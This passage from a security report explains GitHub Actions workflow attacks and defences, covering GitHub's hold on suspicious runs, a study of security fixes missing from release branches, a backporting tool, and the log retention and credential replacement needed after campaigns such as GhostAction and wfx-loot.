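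Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held workflow runs that look malicious, regardless of who pushed the change, until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in browser session. A stolen access token is therefore not enough to release a run. The hold stopped every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked, but GhostAction and wfx-loot ran in many repositories after that date, so the detection misses some attacks. GitHub (2026) announced the hold for public repositories only, so private ones need their own rules.

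### Fixes that never reach other branches

Maintainers who find a fault in a workflow usually correct it on `main`. Many projects also keep release branches, older lines of the code that still receive fixes for users who haven't upgraded. Each branch has its own copy of the workflow files, so the fault can remain on other branches after `main` is fixed. The attackers at Nx got in through such a leftover copy.

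Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured how often security fixes to workflows fail to reach release branches. They ran zizmor before and after 1.9 million workflow edits and counted an edit as a security fix if it removed at least one finding and added none. They found 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects and checked in June 2026 whether each had reached the project's release branches.

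| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still has the fault | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| No longer has the fault | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Doesn't contain the workflow | 171,191 | 36.1% |

Of the branches containing the workflow, 74.0% still had the fault. Only 19,476 of the repaired branches seem to have been fixed deliberately, with a median delay of 243 days. The others probably got the fix when somebody merged newer code.

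All the faulty branches are in 7,172 projects, 29.6% of those studied, which average 31 faulty branches each. Many of these branches are still in use. In a sample of vulnerable branches, 53.7% had received commits within two years.

| Fault | Share of branches with the workflow that still had it |
|---|---|
| Token left on the runner's disk | 93.6% |
| Unpinned action | 91.6% |
| Excessive permissions | 81.7% |
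| Workflow injection | 66.4% |
| Dangerous trigger | 33.0% |
| Condition that is always true | 10.3% |

The faults that attackers can use most directly are less common on old branches, though the two-thirds figure for injection is still high. Some leftover workflow copies can no longer do harm, because GitHub now takes workflows with privileged triggers from the default branch. Copies that start on a push, an ordinary pull request or a manual command can still do harm, and these include many release jobs.

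These counts depend on zizmor. Ma and colleagues checked its findings in 200 files by hand and agreed with 96.8%, while Fares and colleagues put its precision at 23% for the classes they compared. The two teams used different versions and covered different faults, and they probably also differed on whether a risky pattern that nobody could exploit counts as a weakness. The 47.3% is best read as the share of branches with a known security smell. The method also counts deleting a flagged step as a fix.

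Copying a fix across is harder than it sounds. On more than 60% of the unrepaired branches, the place that the original fix changed no longer exists in the same form. Ma and colleagues built a tool, WorkflowBP, that finds the right job or step by its content and then scans the result. They tried it on 12,000 unrepaired files:

| Method | Files repaired |
|---|---|
| WorkflowBP | 67.9% |
| A language model alone | 49.5% |
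| Copying the change | 18.0% |
| An update in the style of Dependabot | 13.0% |

A maintainer can therefore ask an agent to apply a fix to old branches, but should scan each branch afterwards and expect to do much of the work by hand. Deleting unused branches is quicker. As in the Nx case, a read-only default token also limits the damage from forgotten branches.

### Keeping logs and replacing credentials

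After a theft, maintainers need to know which jobs ran and what those jobs could reach, but attackers now remove that evidence. In the wfx-loot campaign, the attacker usually reverted the commit and deleted the run and its logs within a minute. GitHub numbers runs in order, so StepSecurity advises looking for a missing number.

A copy outside the repository is more dependable. GitHub's audit log, which records actions by an organisation's members and apps, still showed the Gheist runs and their deletion. In some organisations, Amazon's log of cloud activity also showed the project's own workflows signing in from the planted branches. Both logs are useful only if someone exports them and keeps them long enough. GitHub deletes workflow logs after 90 days by default, but Gheist used credentials in the autumn that attackers may have had since March. Logs can contain secrets, so access to the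 copy needs to be restricted. If a public log has leaked a key, maintainers should save the log and then take it down.

Replacing credentials has to cover more than the secrets listed in the repository's settings:

- The October version of GhostAction also searched each project's full Git history. A key that someone committed and deleted years ago needs replacing too.
- The developer's own access token, and the tokens that GitHub has issued to connected apps, can plant the same workflow again the next day.
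- If malware on a developer's computer was the source, it will collect the new credentials as well. Somebody has to clean the machine first.

The wfx-loot script could create new Amazon access keys, rewrite a role's trust policy so that any Amazon account could use the role, and add identities to Azure applications. According to Zorz, the changed policy and the Azure identities still work after the project replaces every secret, so an administrator must find and remove them in each affected cloud account.

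Projects can reduce the number of credentials they have to replace by removing access that people no longer use and archiving inactive repositories, which makes them read-only. The GhostAction attacker reached Uber's project through its original author, who still had write access, and pushed the workflow to repositories that had been inactive for a decade. After each replacement, someone should try the old credential to confirm that it fails. Cline revoked the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
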